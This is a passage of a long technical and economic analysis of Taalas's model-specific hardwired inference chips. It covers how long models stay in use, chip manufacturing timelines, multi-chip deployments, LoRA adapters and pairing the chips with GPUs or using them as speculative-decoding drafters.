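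Both figures have flaws. Automated software tests inflate the download count by downloading the same small model repeatedly. A company that downloads Llama once and runs it on its own servers for two years adds one to that count and nothing to OpenRouter's figure. Yet such a company might well buy a hardwired chip. Other evidence does point to a decline. Meta's share of newly published adaptations of open models fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), an analysis of 21 million research articles, found that scientists used Llama less in 2026 than in 2025, even as their use of open models in general grew. Most likely, many existing systems still run Llama 3.1 8B, but relatively few people now choose it for new ones.

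They have better options, such as Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size that was free to download from April 2025, ten months before Taalas showed HC1. Llama 4, released the same month as Qwen3-8B, had no version this small. Qwen3-8B is generally stronger at mathematics, coding and problems that take several steps, partly because it can work through a problem in writing before it answers. The improvement may not matter for sorting customer emails, and users whose old system does the job have a good reason not to switch.

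The same data support ServeTheHome's example, gpt-oss, more strongly than ServeTheHome did. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. The larger gpt-oss had 19 times the benchmark's downloads a week after its release and 20 times after six months. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model, began at four times the benchmark and fell below it within 90 days. Both looked like successes in the first week, when a chipmaker in a hurry would have to choose a model.

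### How many models companies use

The largest body of usage data is in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski analysed 380 trillion tokens that went through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026, which they estimate is about 2% of current world consumption. The average account used more than five models, and 70% of accounts used models from at least two developers.

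These figures are weak evidence against single-model chips because we can infer little from them about how long any one task stays on a model. The data treat each version as a separate model, so a customer who upgraded from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 counts as using two. An account with five models may have moved one task through five versions, or it may have given five tasks a model each and left them there. A single-model chip would not suit the first customer but might be ideal for the second. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to switch models, because many are developers, as Borri and colleagues acknowledge, and the service is designed to make switching easy.

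Demand for open models on OpenRouter can shift abruptly. Lambert and Brand report that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025 and 31.1% by January 2026. A new model from the phone maker Xiaomi rose from nothing to 27.2% in about a month. At almost any time, a few models had enough traffic to justify a chip, but the models in that group changed quickly.

a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* explains why some of the traffic stays anyway. It draws on Aubakirova (2026), in *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens written with four co-authors. When a model is the first to solve a particular problem well, the customers who had that problem build around it and tend to remain. Those who arrive later are often just trying it out, and leave for the next release. If this is right, a chipmaker should look at how many of a model's earliest users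 are still there after a few months and ignore the excitement at launch. Waiting for that evidence, though, uses up part of the service life.

Surveys of larger companies show a steadier market, although AI investors paid for several of them. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at startups and larger companies in mid-2025 and found spending consolidating around a few strong closed models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for a16z, another venture capital firm. OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

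An Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents, summarised in SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now*, suggests that companies add suppliers more than they replace them. The share using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026. OpenAI's share fell only from a peak of 62% to 56%. The two March figures total 104%, so at least 4% must use both, and the overlap is probably far larger.

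Startups change models faster. The investor Tunguz writes in *The AI Colander* that they build on whichever model is best one month and switch the next. This is his observation about the market rather than a survey result, but it fits the release dates.

A cheaper chip could address only some of the reasons companies switch models. Menlo's 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, let organisations give more than one reason, and 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. A hardwired chip with low running costs might keep customers who would have left over price, but it can do little for those who want capabilities the model lacks.

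Many companies don't choose a model at all. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated in December that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI that year, including $19 billion on finished software. According to Aigazine's *Enterprise AI market hits $37B as Meta's Llama slips*, a summary of the same report, companies bought 76% of their AI systems ready-made. The seller of a meeting-notes program, for example, picks one model for all its customers and decides when to change it, so the seller can have both the volume and the stability that an individual customer lacks.

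Developers can combine demand on an even larger scale. Borri and colleagues cite Google's figure of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026. A model version that handled 1% of that would process 32 trillion tokens a month, while one HC1 could write about 44 billion. That is enough work for roughly 700 chips, or fewer if, as is likely, most of the tokens are text that the model reads rather than writes. The volume objection is therefore weak when applied to a large AI company.

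### Which work could stay on one model

A suitable task needs to stay the same for a long time and come in large amounts. It also needs to involve a lot of writing, which discussions of "stable, high-volume" work tend to leave out. The memory limit slows a GPU down mainly when it writes. When it reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together and fetch the weights once. For an email of 1,000 tokens:

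- choosing a label for it, such as "complaint", takes about one pass through the weights
- writing a 300-token reply takes about 300

**Classification** is a weaker candidate for a single-model chip than it first appears. A company's categories may not change for years, and a small model can often do the job well enough, but GPUs already handle it efficiently and Taalas's speed at generating text adds very little. Releasebot reports that Google released Gemini Decision 1, a model for sorting and grading, in November 2026 with no charge for output tokens.

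**Extraction**, such as pulling names, dates and amounts out of contracts, is similar, with long inputs and short outputs. Long inputs also take up a lot of the chip. At 16 bits, the KV cache for a 5,000-token contract would need about 31 billion of HC1's 53 billion transistors.

**Transcription** has the best record of stability. OpenAI began selling its speech recognition model whisper-1 in March 2023 and will shut it down in February 2027, after almost four years. Its intended successor, gpt-4o-transcribe, arrived in 2025 and will close on the same day. People's speech doesn't change much from year to year, and accuracy that was good enough in 2023 still is. OpenAI has also published Whisper's weights, so a chipmaker could use them freely. The drawback is that even its largest version has only about 1.5 billion weights, so it is already cheap to run on a GPU.

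Voice agents, which hold spoken conversations with customers, need quick answers, but not always as quick as HC1's. An H200 can write a 30-token reply in 0.13 seconds, and few callers would notice a faster one. The extra speed would help more if the model first worked through the problem in 1,000 tokens that the caller never hears, which would take an H200 more than four seconds and a chip with HC1's speed about 0.06 seconds. But voice models are changing quickly. Google released Gemini 3.8 Live in September 2026 and its successor 11 weeks later, and OpenAI will shut down gpt-realtime in January 2027, after 17 months.

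Translation and routine rewriting may suit the chip better than any of these. The output is about as long as the input, the task hardly changes, and a company with a large catalogue or a busy help desk has a steady supply of text.

**Software agents** generate the most traffic, but their choice of model is the least stable. Borri and colleagues found that by April 2026 about half of OpenRouter's tokens came from requests in which a model used outside tools, up from almost none in 2024. AnySilicon's *AMD to Acquire Taalas, Adding Model-Specific Silicon to Its AI Inference Strategy* (2026) calculates that an agent writing 25,000 tokens in sequence would need 125 seconds at 200 tokens per second and about two seconds at 12,000. However, much of this traffic is programming, where a better model saves expensive human time and customers adopt it quickly.

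One way around this is to hardwire only the model that does routine work. An agent system can use a strong model to plan and a cheaper one for simple steps, such as searching files or summarising what it finds. Google sells Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite partly for this purpose. The planning model could run on GPUs and change every ten weeks while the cheaper one stayed on a hardwired chip. The owner would still have to check that each new planning model worked well with the hardwired one, but that is easier than replacing both.

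### Closed models need their developer's consent

Taalas can build a chip for a model only if it has the weights. It can download the weights for Llama or Qwen, subject to the licence. For Claude, GPT or Gemini it needs the developer's agreement, and large companies use those models for most of their AI work. Menlo's surveys put the share of open models in enterprise use at 19% in late 2024 and 13% in mid-2025, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*, and Aigazine gives 11% for the end of 2025. Llama alone had 9% in the mid-2025 survey, BigDATAwire reports. More than a third of the companies in the a16z survey preferred closed models, and one of their reasons was that closed models improve faster. Companies that choose a supplier for that reason are unlikely to buy a chip whose model is fixed.

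A closed developer would still be the best customer Taalas could have. It knows how much traffic each version gets and decides when to retire it, so it could commit to using a chip for two years. It also has the final weights before release, so it could order chips while it was still testing the model. But it would have to trust another company with those weights, its most valuable property, and every chip would contain a physical copy of them. It would probably want to keep the chips in data centres it controls. AMD has GPU deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is at least in a position to propose such an arrangement.

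## How long it takes to turn a new model into working chips

Work on a hardwired chip can begin only when the developer has finalized the model's weights, because any later change to them would change the circuit. Customers can usually start running the same model on GPUs straight away, so each week spent making the chip shortens its useful life by a week. A chip that took eight months to make would be ready only halfway through the 16 months that a typical closed model from 2025 was available.

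### The steps from weights to a working server

Someone first has to compress the weights to the chip's number format and check how much worse the answers get. A GPU operator who misses a problem at this stage can load a better version the next day, but the owner of a hardwired chip is stuck with it. But Bajic told The Next Platform that Taalas's circuits are fully digital, so ordinary software should be able to reproduce their arithmetic exactly. A customer could test the compressed model on GPUs before anyone orders a mask.

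Engineers next turn the design into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire on every layer, and check that it will behave as intended. Design is the longest stage for a new chip. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts it at 18 to 24 months for a custom chip designed from scratch. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives the same range for an advanced chip and adds that it often takes longer. Design ends with tape-out. A specialist workshop then makes the masks, which usually takes several weeks for a full set.

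The factory then builds up the layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many copies of the chip. For each layer it coats the wafer, exposes it through a mask, etches it and cleans it, and the wafer spends a lot of time queuing for machines in between. A common rule of thumb is a day to a day and a half per layer. For a chip with 100 layers:

100 layers × 1 to 1.5 days = 100 to 150 days

That is between three and five months. Testing the chips, cutting them apart and sealing them in packages commonly adds about a month, and longer if the package also has to hold HBM. After that, someone has to mount the chips on cards, build the servers, get the software running and install everything in a data centre. If the first chips have a fault, the engineers need new masks and the factory has to repeat part of the work.

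### What OpenAI's nine months cover

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how long a well-funded company takes to develop a chip when it is trying to move quickly. OpenAI designed Jalapeño, a programmable accelerator for inference, with the chip company Broadcom. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the work had taken nine months, and that it believed no advanced chip of this kind had ever been developed faster. The announcement's summary describes this as the time from design to production, but according to the more precise main text, the nine months ended at tape-out, before the factory had made any chips.

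Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give a longer history. They visited OpenAI's laboratory for the research firm SemiAnalysis and watched the chip run their benchmark. Their dates, together with OpenAI's target for the first deployment, give this timeline:

| Stage | Date | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First hires and start of design | mid-2024 | 0 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 |
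| First chips in the laboratory | about May 2026 | 22 |
| First deployment (planned) | end of 2026 | 29 |
| Most of the first production run (planned) | end of 2027 | 41 |

OpenAI's nine months would have begun around February 2025, when the project was already about seven months old. OpenAI is probably counting from the start of detailed design.

The time after tape-out is a better guide for Taalas, because it claims to have automated most of the design work for each new version. OpenAI waited about six months after tape-out for working chips. Nvidia taped out Rubin, its newest GPU, in October 2025, and Shan and colleagues report that customers were only starting to receive systems ten months later, in late August 2026. Even if the design had taken no time, neither company could have served customers within two months of receiving a model.

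However, OpenAI has to go through this only once for each generation of chip. A new model on Jalapeño needs only new software. DeepSeek R1 uses an unusual form of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, and OpenAI had no code of its own for this form before the benchmark. Its coding agent, Codex, wrote the code without help from OpenAI's specialists. Jalapeño then ran R1 at more than 700 tokens per second for a single user, and in less than two weeks the team more than doubled the chip's throughput in some settings. Taalas's two months should be compared with the time this software work takes, as well as with the two years that a new chip needs.

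Taalas developed its first chip no faster than other companies do. It showed HC1 two and a half years after it was founded. The two-month claim applies only to later versions that reuse the same basic design.

### How Taalas avoids most of the work

All but two of the layers on a Taalas chip are the same for every model. TSMC can therefore process wafers up to the first layer that carries weights and then store them. When a model arrives, Taalas's software works out the pattern for the two remaining masks. TSMC then makes those masks and finishes the stored wafers.

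Taalas has not said that TSMC keeps such a stock, but the two-month claim would be hard to meet without one. At the usual pace, building 100 layers on bare silicon takes more than three months, not including packaging.

Even with a stock, the schedule is tight. The Daily Pac's *Taalas is replacing programmable GPUs* (2026), a blog post, puts the software's share of the work at roughly a week. The other figures in this table are assumptions, and fairly optimistic ones:

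| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Turning the weights into a layout | 7 |
| Making two masks | 10 |
| Testing and packaging the chips | 14 |
| Building and checking the cards | 7 |
| Left over for finishing the wafers | 23 |
| **Total** | **61** |

At a day to a day and a half per layer, 23 days is enough for 15 to 23 layers, so the two weight layers would have to be near the top of the chip. The Daily Pac does say that Taalas changes the top metal layers, although it is a weak source for this detail. If the weights were halfway up, the 50 layers above them would take 50 to 75 days and the claim would fail.

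The size of the stock also limits how many chips Taalas can deliver quickly. The Next Platform suggests that a customer might order between a few hundred thousand and a few million chips. At sixty chips per wafer, 300,000 chips would need 5,000 wafers if every chip works. Someone would have to pay for those wafers months in advance, without knowing which model would go on them. Any chips beyond the stock would take the usual three to five months in the factory, plus packaging. The two-month claim is therefore most believable for small orders, which have the highest mask and engineering costs per chip.

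### Earlier chips that used the same idea

Chipmakers have customised chips in the last few manufacturing steps for about sixty years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes read-only memory chips built as a grid of tiny components, with a final mask that connected only those the customer's data required. Sylvania made a 256-bit chip for Honeywell in 1965. A technician programmed samples by scratching away metal links by hand, one bit at a time, while production orders used a custom mask. HC1 stores its weights in much the same way, but with billions of connections.

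Gate arrays extended the method from data to logic. The factory made wafers of unconnected transistors, and each customer's design determined only the wiring on top. Ferranti and Interdesign were making them by 1967, according to Wikipedia's article *Application-specific integrated circuit*.

EE Times, in *Taalas Specializes to Extremes for Extraordinary Token Speed*, reports that Taalas borrowed some of its ideas from the structured ASICs of the early 2000s, which were more elaborate gate arrays. They came with finished blocks such as memory and fast input and output circuits, so customers had less to design. They lost ground for several reasons:

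- The customer still had to design the logic and check that it worked, which took most of the time. Saving a few weeks in the factory did little for a project that lasted a year.
- The standard pattern never fitted exactly. Customers paid for blocks they didn't use, and got a slower and larger chip than a fully custom design would have given them.
- Reconfigurable FPGAs became larger and cheaper with each generation. They took the orders that were too small to justify a custom chip.

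LSI Logic, one of the main suppliers, dropped its structured ASIC line in 2006. A smaller company called eASIC kept going, and Intel bought it in 2018.

Taalas avoids the first of these problems almost entirely. Its customers supply a finished table of weights, so no one has to design new circuits, and software can check that each weight is in the right place. Most of the schedule is therefore time in the factory, and cutting that time noticeably shortens the whole process.

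The second problem remains. A model with 5 billion weights would leave more than a third of HC1's weight storage empty, and a model with 9 billion would not fit on one chip. GPUs are now the competitor that FPGAs were then, and they also improve quickly. Taalas's speed advantage is large enough to outweigh a poor fit, but it would have to stay large as GPUs get better.

### Where the two months start and stop

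Bajic counts the two months from the moment Taalas receives a model it has never seen before until that model exists in hardware. That could mean a bare chip or a working card. Other accounts use different end points:

| Account | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajic | Taalas receives the model | the model in hardware | two months |
| The Next Platform | model weights | cards ready to run the model | two months |
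| The Daily Pac | model weights | finished silicon | two months |
| Futurum | TSMC starts work | a model-specific chip | about two months |

XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* gives a more cautious estimate of up to three months for customising the masked layers, compared with several years for a new generation of GPU.

The Next Platform, which interviewed both Bajic and Paresh Kharya, who runs Taalas's products, gives the most demanding version of the timeline. If Futurum is right that TSMC needs the whole two months, adding a week of design and two or three weeks of packaging and card assembly would bring the total to about three months. For a model with a service life of 16 months, taking three months instead of two makes little difference, because it leaves 13 months of use instead of 14. The extra month would matter much more for a model that lasts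 only six months.

Every version of the claim leaves out the time a customer needs to choose a model, approve the compressed version and install thousands of cards. Even if manufacturing goes to plan, a large customer should probably allow four or five months between final weights and a service running at full capacity. Only a developer that orders chips before releasing its model could recover some of this time.

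### What Taalas has delivered so far

We can learn little from HC1's history about how quickly Taalas can repeat the process. Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when the chip appeared. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, noted that only the next generation would use 4-bit weights and guessed that new models must have quite a long lead time. But Taalas had to design the whole chip before it could put any model on it, and it began about a year before Meta released Llama 3.1 8B.

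A second model on the same base design would be a much better test. In February 2026, Bajic promised one, a mid-sized model that reasons in writing before it answers. It was due in Taalas's laboratory that spring and on its public service soon afterwards. A frontier model, meaning one close to the best available, would follow on HC2 in the winter. The Next Platform instead reported that the next step would be a version of Llama 3.1 with 20 billion weights, due by summer. Meta never released Llama 3.1 in that size, and a model that large would need three HC1 chips, so the article may have combined plans for two products.

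Neither product appears in the later coverage. In August, SiliconANGLE called HC1 a first test chip and described HC2 only by the models it was meant to run. Slashdot's *AMD Buys AI Chip Startup Taalas That Hardwires AI Models* reported that chips for larger models were still in development. On 20 November, three days after AMD completed the purchase, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) mentioned only HC1 and said it was still unclear how AMD would combine the technology with its other products. As of early December 2026, HC1 with Llama 3.1 8B seems to be the only chip Taalas has shown publicly.

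HC2 is not late yet, since winter has barely begun, but a launch by the end of the year looks unlikely. The missing reasoning model is more worrying, because it was supposed to use an existing base design and more than nine months have passed since the announcement, enough time for four consecutive two-month cycles. There could be an innocent explanation. Taalas spent part of that time selling itself to AMD, which may have wanted the engineers to work on something else. The model could also be running unannounced in a laboratory.

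Still, nobody outside the company has seen the shortcut produce a second chip. Futurum writes that Taalas proved it can ship silicon in two months, but the same article ends by listing the two-month figure among those that need validation in production. That caution is more accurate than the claim of proof. The method is technically plausible, and similar methods have worked since the 1960s, but the two-month figure is still a forecast.

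### Models that need many chips

The best models are far too large for one chip. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, so it would need 34 chips at HC2's planned 20 billion weights per chip. The Next Platform guessed that Taalas's simulation used about 35. Zuhair gives 30 in *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon*, or about 22.4 billion weights per chip. R1's structure may explain the lower number. Most of its 61 layers have about 11.5 billion weights each, so a chip with slightly more capacity than planned could hold two whole layers, and about 30 such chips would hold the model.

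Kharya told The Next Platform that a few tens of chips would be enough even for models with trillions of weights. That holds for one trillion weights, which need 50 chips, but two trillion need 100, which is more than a few tens.

Each of these chips holds a different part of the model, so each needs its own pair of masks. R1 would need 68 masks and a trillion-weight model would need 100, about as many as a complete set for an entirely new chip. The factory can process the designs at the same time, so 34 chips need not take 34 times as long as one, but the system isn't ready until the last chip is finished.

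The factory also has to produce matching numbers of working chips of each design. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 chips and 60% of them work, which gives 36 good chips on average. The number varies by chance from wafer to wafer. If the factory made one wafer for each of R1's 34 designs, the worst wafer would typically yield only about 28 good chips, so the factory could assemble only about 28 complete sets instead of 36. The waste falls to about 4% with 25 wafers of each design, so this is mainly a problem for small orders.

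Spare parts are a problem at any scale. Take an operator with 100 sets, or 3,400 chips, and assume that 2% of the chips fail each year. That means about 68 failures. If all the chips were identical, 82 spares would cover the year's failures 19 times out of 20. With 34 different types, the operator can't know which ones will fail, and needs about seven of each for the same level of safety:

34 types × 7 spares = 238 spares

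That is nearly three times as many. At the same failure rate, each set has about an even chance of losing a chip during the year, and it can't run the full model until someone replaces that chip. Large models on GPUs have this problem too, but any working GPU of the same kind can replace a failed one.

Updates are the most expensive part. Retraining a model usually changes weights slightly throughout, so a small correction to R1 could make all 34 designs out of date at once, unless an adapter can supply the correction.

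### When the architecture changes

The discussion so far has assumed that a new model differs from the old one mainly in its weights. Its architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and the operations it performs in them, can also differ. A retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B would keep the original architecture, so two new masks would be enough.

Moderate changes may be possible too, because the two custom layers also affect how data moves through the chip. XPU.pub infers that Taalas builds its chips from standard blocks, such as groups of multipliers, and connects them with switches that the chip sets when it starts up. If so, a model that arranges familiar operations differently would need new weights and switch settings, but no new circuits.

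Qwen3-8B would be a good test of this. It is close to Llama 3.1 8B in size and design, but has 36 layers instead of 32 and about 8.2 billion weights instead of 8 billion. It also has an extra step within attention that rescales some of the numbers, which a GPU owner can add with a few lines of code. HC1 would need room for the additional weights and a circuit that can rescale the numbers at the right point. Taalas has not said whether the chip has either.

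A model that uses a different number format, or an operation that none of the existing blocks can perform, would require a new base design. For example, Taalas's move from HC1's 3-bit weights to standard 4-bit ones has to wait for its second generation of silicon.

A new base design requires nearly all the steps that the shortcut avoids. Engineers have to design and check new circuits, the workshop has to make a full set of masks, and the factory has to start from bare silicon. Taalas's software may not speed this up much. Bajic told The Next Platform that his team designed HC1 from scratch and laid out many of its circuits by hand, a method he compared to the 1970s. A second base should take less time than the first, but Jalapeño's six months from tape-out to working chips suggest that manufacturing alone would take far longer than two months.

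The stored wafers can also become obsolete. They can carry any model that suits their base design, so they outlast a single model, but become scrap when customers move to an architecture the base can't run. Taalas planned to have HC2 in use within about a year of showing HC1. At that pace, a large stock of unfinished wafers could go out of date almost as quickly as the models.

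## What can still change once the chip is made

A replacement for a hardwired chip takes months to arrive, but owners can still change some things on the one they have. Users of HC1 can write any prompt, and a server can add instructions or retrieved documents to it, just as with a GPU. Bajic also lists LoRA adapters and the size of the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) as adjustable.

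XPU.pub thinks the chip also has codebooks, which are short lists of values loaded at startup. For each weight, a chip of this kind stores a position in a list instead of the weight itself. XPU.pub believes that editing the lists might let an owner run later point releases of the model, but that seems optimistic. A 3-bit weight can point to only eight values. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 large tables of weights in its layers, so with one list per table the owner could adjust 1,792 numbers. Each change would typically shift millions of weights together, whereas retraining changes weights individually.

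### How a LoRA adapter works

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning, the ordinary way to retrain a finished model for a new purpose, can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

new weights = W + BA

Many of the matrices in Llama 3.1 8B measure 4,096 by 4,096. For an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns:

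- W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights
- A and B together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights

The adapter is less than 1% of the size of the matrix it adjusts. Matrix A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and matrix B expands those 16 into 4,096 corrections. The corrections can therefore vary in only 16 independent ways, however long the training lasts. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections but takes more memory.

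A GPU operator can add BA to W once, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. HC1 can't do this because W is fixed in its wiring, so it has to compute the adapter's correction separately for every token. This adds little arithmetic, since a rank-16 adapter for all 224 matrices has about 42 million weights, or 0.5% of the model's total.

Memory is the tighter limit, because adapters share the chip's SRAM with the KV cache. This table assumes 16-bit numbers and six transistors per bit:

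| Contents of the SRAM | Transistors needed |
|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 8 | 2 billion |
| Adapter of rank 16 | 4 billion |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 16 billion |
| KV cache for 1,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| KV cache for 5,000 tokens | 31 billion |
| KV cache for 128,000 tokens, the most Llama 3.1 accepts | more than 800 billion |

The context window is adjustable, but only within a small range. HC1 has about 45 billion transistors apart from those that hold the weights, and some of them must do jobs other than storing the cache. With a 16-bit cache, the chip could therefore keep at most about 7,000 tokens of conversation, or 6,500 with a rank-16 adapter loaded. A 4-bit cache would quadruple that, but the same model can handle far more on a GPU.

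Adapters could make it easier to find enough work for a chip. A rank-16 adapter is 84 megabytes, which a typical server connection of 32 gigabytes per second can deliver in under 3 milliseconds. If HC1 can swap adapters that quickly, a cloud company could use the same chips to serve hundreds of customers, each with their own version of the model.

### What adapters can and cannot learn

The best-known comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning is Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues. They reasoned that changing every weight seems wasteful when a model is adapted on far less data than it was trained on. They trained Llama and Qwen models with adapters of many ranks and compared the results with full fine-tuning on the same data. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, reports that a well-configured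 adapter can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the training compute.

As Kellogg (2025) summarizes the result, adapters are as good as full fine-tuning as long as the data set is small and the job isn't pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language and facts from trillions of tokens. Adapters also have to cover all parts of the model, because those attached only to attention do noticeably worse. Adapters work very well for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and gets a score. A score contains far less information than a page of text, so even a small adapter has room for what the model learns.

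Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, measured when small adapters run out of capacity on one practical task, writing clinical notes. With up to 30,000 training examples, adapters of rank 8 and above did as well as full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000. A rank-8 adapter would need only about 4% of HC1's transistors, but the cache would be harder to fit. Each example had about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and a 16-bit cache for those 6,000 tokens would take up nearly all the remaining space.

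LoRA and full fine-tuning can score equally on a task and still produce different models. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods changed the weights in structurally different ways. A company that tests its adapter only on the new task could therefore miss a change in how the model performs on other tasks.

Making the adapter bigger doesn't reliably overcome the limits. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* argues that LoRA works because it keeps changes small and simple, and finds that models do worse on new examples once training goes beyond that. Better training methods look more promising. In *LoFT*, Tastan and colleagues make adapter training behave more like full fine-tuning, and report a much smaller gap between the two with no extra computation when the model runs. An owner could load such an adapter onto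 a chip made years earlier.

All this research used programmable hardware. HC1's base model is also heavily compressed, so an adapter trained on Meta's original weights would correct a slightly different model from the one on the chip. Training the adapter on a copy of the compressed model would avoid the mismatch and might recover some of the quality lost to compression. Adapters will probably be harder to use on the large models planned for HC2. Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of each layer into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Kellogg notes that the training data must then exercise all the experts. In DeepSeek R1, rank-16 adapters for every expert would total about 6.6 billion weights.

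### What a business might want to change

**A new task** is the easiest case. If a company has used the chip to answer customer emails and now wants it to summarise complaints in a fixed format, training a small adapter on a few thousand examples should be enough, as long as the original model has the necessary ability.

**New facts** are better supplied in the prompt. Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, so they don't include last week's price list, but a server can look up the relevant page and add it to the prompt. This works on HC1 for a page or two, but a 200-page contract would need more SRAM than the chip has. Training an adapter on the new facts is a poor substitute, because it resembles pretraining and would need repeating whenever the facts changed.

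**A safety fix** depends on the fault. Suppose a model reveals personal details when a user phrases a request in a certain way. The operator can block such requests with ordinary software before they reach the chip, and can train an adapter to refuse them, since adapters handle narrow changes in behaviour well. But for each customer who already uses an adapter, the operator has to combine the two adapters and test the result. The original weights stay on the chip, so the fault returns whenever someone runs the chip without the fix.

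An adapter can't provide **a better base model**. It might teach Llama 3.1 8B to work through problems in writing before it answers, but it can't supply the knowledge and skill that a newer model gained from training on trillions of additional tokens. The Register's report on the AMD deal, which Autobound (2026) republished, likewise says that any change much bigger than a LoRA adapter requires a re-spin, meaning a new version of the chip.

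Speed can make up for a little of the difference. The Weekly Kaitchup suggests having the chip write several answers and select the best. HC1 could write 25 answers of 300 tokens each in under half a second, while an H200 would need 1.3 seconds to write one for a single user. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 25 answers is right about 85% of the time. But real errors are rarely independent. A model that has learned something false will usually repeat it, in which case taking the majority answer doesn't help.

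### GPUs for the prompt and a hardwired chip for the answer

An owner can also get some flexibility from the machines around the chip. GPUs process prompts efficiently (the prefill stage), and memory slows them mainly when they generate the answer (the decode stage). XPU.pub therefore suggests that GPUs could handle prefill and Taalas chips could handle decode.

The GPU would have to send the chip the KV cache for the whole prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits that is about 131 kilobytes per token, so a 2,000-token prompt produces 262 megabytes. At 32 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes 8 milliseconds. To see what this does to the total time, suppose the answer has 300 tokens and an H200 reads the prompt at half its rated arithmetic speed:

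| | H200 alone | H200 and HC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 65 ms | 65 ms |
| Sending the KV cache | – | 8 ms |
| Writing the answer | 1,304 ms | 18 ms |
| **Total** | **1,369 ms** | **91 ms** |

A GPU paired with HC1 is 15 times faster than the GPU alone, though this is much less than HC1's speed advantage in generating text. The GPU now accounts for most of the wait. If HC1 serves one user at a time, it would take three or four GPUs to supply it with prompts, so most of the machines in such a system would still be programmable.

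Pairing the chip with GPUs doesn't let it run a new model. A model can't use a KV cache produced by different weights, so both machines have to run the same model with the same adapter, and the GPU should ideally use the compressed weights too. When customers want a different model, the owner can at least load it onto the GPUs. The chip also still has to hold the full cache while it generates text, so the GPUs don't solve the problem of long documents.

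Yao Jinxin's proposal, which Harold describes, would solve that problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts hold most of the weights and don't change after training. Yao would put them on hardwired chips and leave attention and the KV cache to a programmable one, which has plenty of memory. The difficulty is that the work then has to pass back and forth within every layer. DeepSeek R1 has 58 layers with experts, so each token would cross between chips 116 times. At an assumed two microseconds per crossing:

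116 × 2 microseconds = 232 microseconds per token, or about 4,300 tokens per second

That is the upper limit for one user, not counting the time either chip spends calculating, and it is barely a third of the 12,000 that Taalas simulated for R1. It would still be very fast by GPU standards.

### An old model as a drafter

Speculative decoding might keep a hardwired chip useful after its model is too weak to answer questions by itself, because that model could still guess tokens for a larger one. As vLLM's *EAGLE3 Speculative Decoding on AMD Instinct GPUs* (2026) explains, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass instead of making a separate pass for each token. The large model can process the guesses in parallel, as it does the tokens of a prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own.

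The saving depends on how often the large model accepts a guess. Call that probability a, assume it is the same for every token, and let the small model draft k tokens at a time. The first guess survives with probability a, the first two with a², and so on. Adding the large model's own token gives the expected number of tokens per check:

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With an acceptance rate of 80% and four drafted tokens, each check yields an average of (1 − 0.8⁵) / 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens, instead of one. Drafting 16 tokens raises the average to 4.9, and no draft length can raise it above five at this acceptance rate.

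The next table compares drafters for a large model that takes 20 milliseconds per pass. It assumes 80% acceptance throughout and ignores the time needed to send tokens between machines:

| Drafter | Time per drafted token | Tokens per second, drafting 4 | Tokens per second, drafting 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 | 4.3 ms | 90 | 55 |
| A very small draft model on a GPU | 1 ms | 140 | 136 |
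| Llama 3.1 8B on HC1 | 0.06 ms | 166 | 233 |

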